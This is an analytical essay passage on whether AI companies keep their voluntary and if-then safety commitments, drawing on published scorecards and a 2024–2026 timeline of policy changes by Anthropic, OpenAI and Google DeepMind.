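Independent scorecards don't establish how well companies keep if-then commitments, because most of them measure something else. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang and colleagues, comes closest to measuring this. It used specific indicators for each of eight promises that companies had made to the White House from 2023 onwards, and scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over 50 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

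A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights and published nothing about it. The promises also concerned practices such as testing and reporting, and none required a company to halt at a given level of capability.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. They measure the quality of the companies' promises, not whether the companies kept them.

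The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on their conduct as well as their plans. In its winter 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and five others got grades in the D range. All three studies came out before Anthropic dropped its pledge and before Astra reached Critical.

Anthropic now also grades its own progress on public safety goals. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company completed an automated system for finding weaknesses in its safeguards, almost three months ahead of its target. The goal was for the system to match or beat the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for such weaknesses. Nonbinding public goals can evidently lead to useful work, but a company that sets and grades its own goals can choose ones it expects to meet.

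### Do commitments bend, or do developers learn?

This record could mean that companies weaken their commitments when these begin to constrain them, or that they revise them as they learn more about the models and the dangers.

| Date | Developer | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Self-replication threshold becomes a checkpoint | Threshold redefined |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Drops promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Commitment dropped |
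| March 2025 | Google DeepMind | Safety report follows a public release | Compliance disputed |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Stops tracking persuasion and adds a competitor clause | Threshold and safeguards redefined |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic | Excludes more insiders from its security standard | Safeguard redefined |
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic | Activates ASL-3 | Early response as a precaution |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | Treats ChatGPT agent as High for biology | Early response as a precaution |
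| 2025 | Google DeepMind | Adds precautions for models at alert levels | Early response as a precaution |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity | Early response, with compliance disputed |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Gives up the pledge to pause | Commitment dropped |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Cannot rule out that Astra is Critical | Early response as a precaution |
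| September 2026 | OpenAI | Confirms that Astra is Critical | Response triggered |

Timing alone doesn't show whether a company changed a rule to escape it or to fix it. A company that wants to escape a rule will change it just before it applies, but that is also when an honest company finds out that the rule doesn't work. Anthropic, for example, couldn't know how little it would learn from its quick biology tests until its models began to pass them.

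The direction of the changes is more informative, because companies that were only learning should tighten rules that are about to apply roughly as often as they loosen them. When Anthropic tightened its policy, it mostly added reports, outside review or thresholds that were still some way off, such as one added in March 2025 for helping state weapons programmes. The rules it loosened were often about to apply, including those on insiders and on defining the next tests. This favours the view that companies weaken their commitments as thresholds come near. OpenAI's changes after the Hugging Face break-in are evidence against that view, because the company imposed stricter rules on models it was already training.

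The reasons companies give for dropping a promise are also evidence, especially if they could have given the same reasons when they made it. Anthropic could not fully have known in 2023 how its biology tests would go or how slowly governments would act. But it had already considered then that other companies might build dangerous models, and had rejected that as an excuse. When it later cited competition to justify dropping the pledge, the main change was how much it might lose by pausing.

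Compliance is also better evidence that a developer will keep its promises when it has to give up more to comply. Suppose the developer in the running example can go past 100 without a penalty if it adds safeguards that reduce its total by 5 points. It ends up with 125 if it adds them and continues, and 100 if it stops. A company that adds the safeguards has kept its promise, but this doesn't show that it would have stopped if it couldn't build them. ASL-3 was a case of this kind. OpenAI's pauses are better evidence, because OpenAI gave up time while its rivals could continue.

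Anthropic's record fits the first reading better when the promised response was a halt, and fits the second better when the problem was how to measure a capability. A clearer test would be a model that reaches a threshold when its safeguards are far from ready, a rival is close behind and no recent incident has put the company under pressure. Astra came closest, but OpenAI was still dealing with the Hugging Face break-in and finished the safeguards within weeks.
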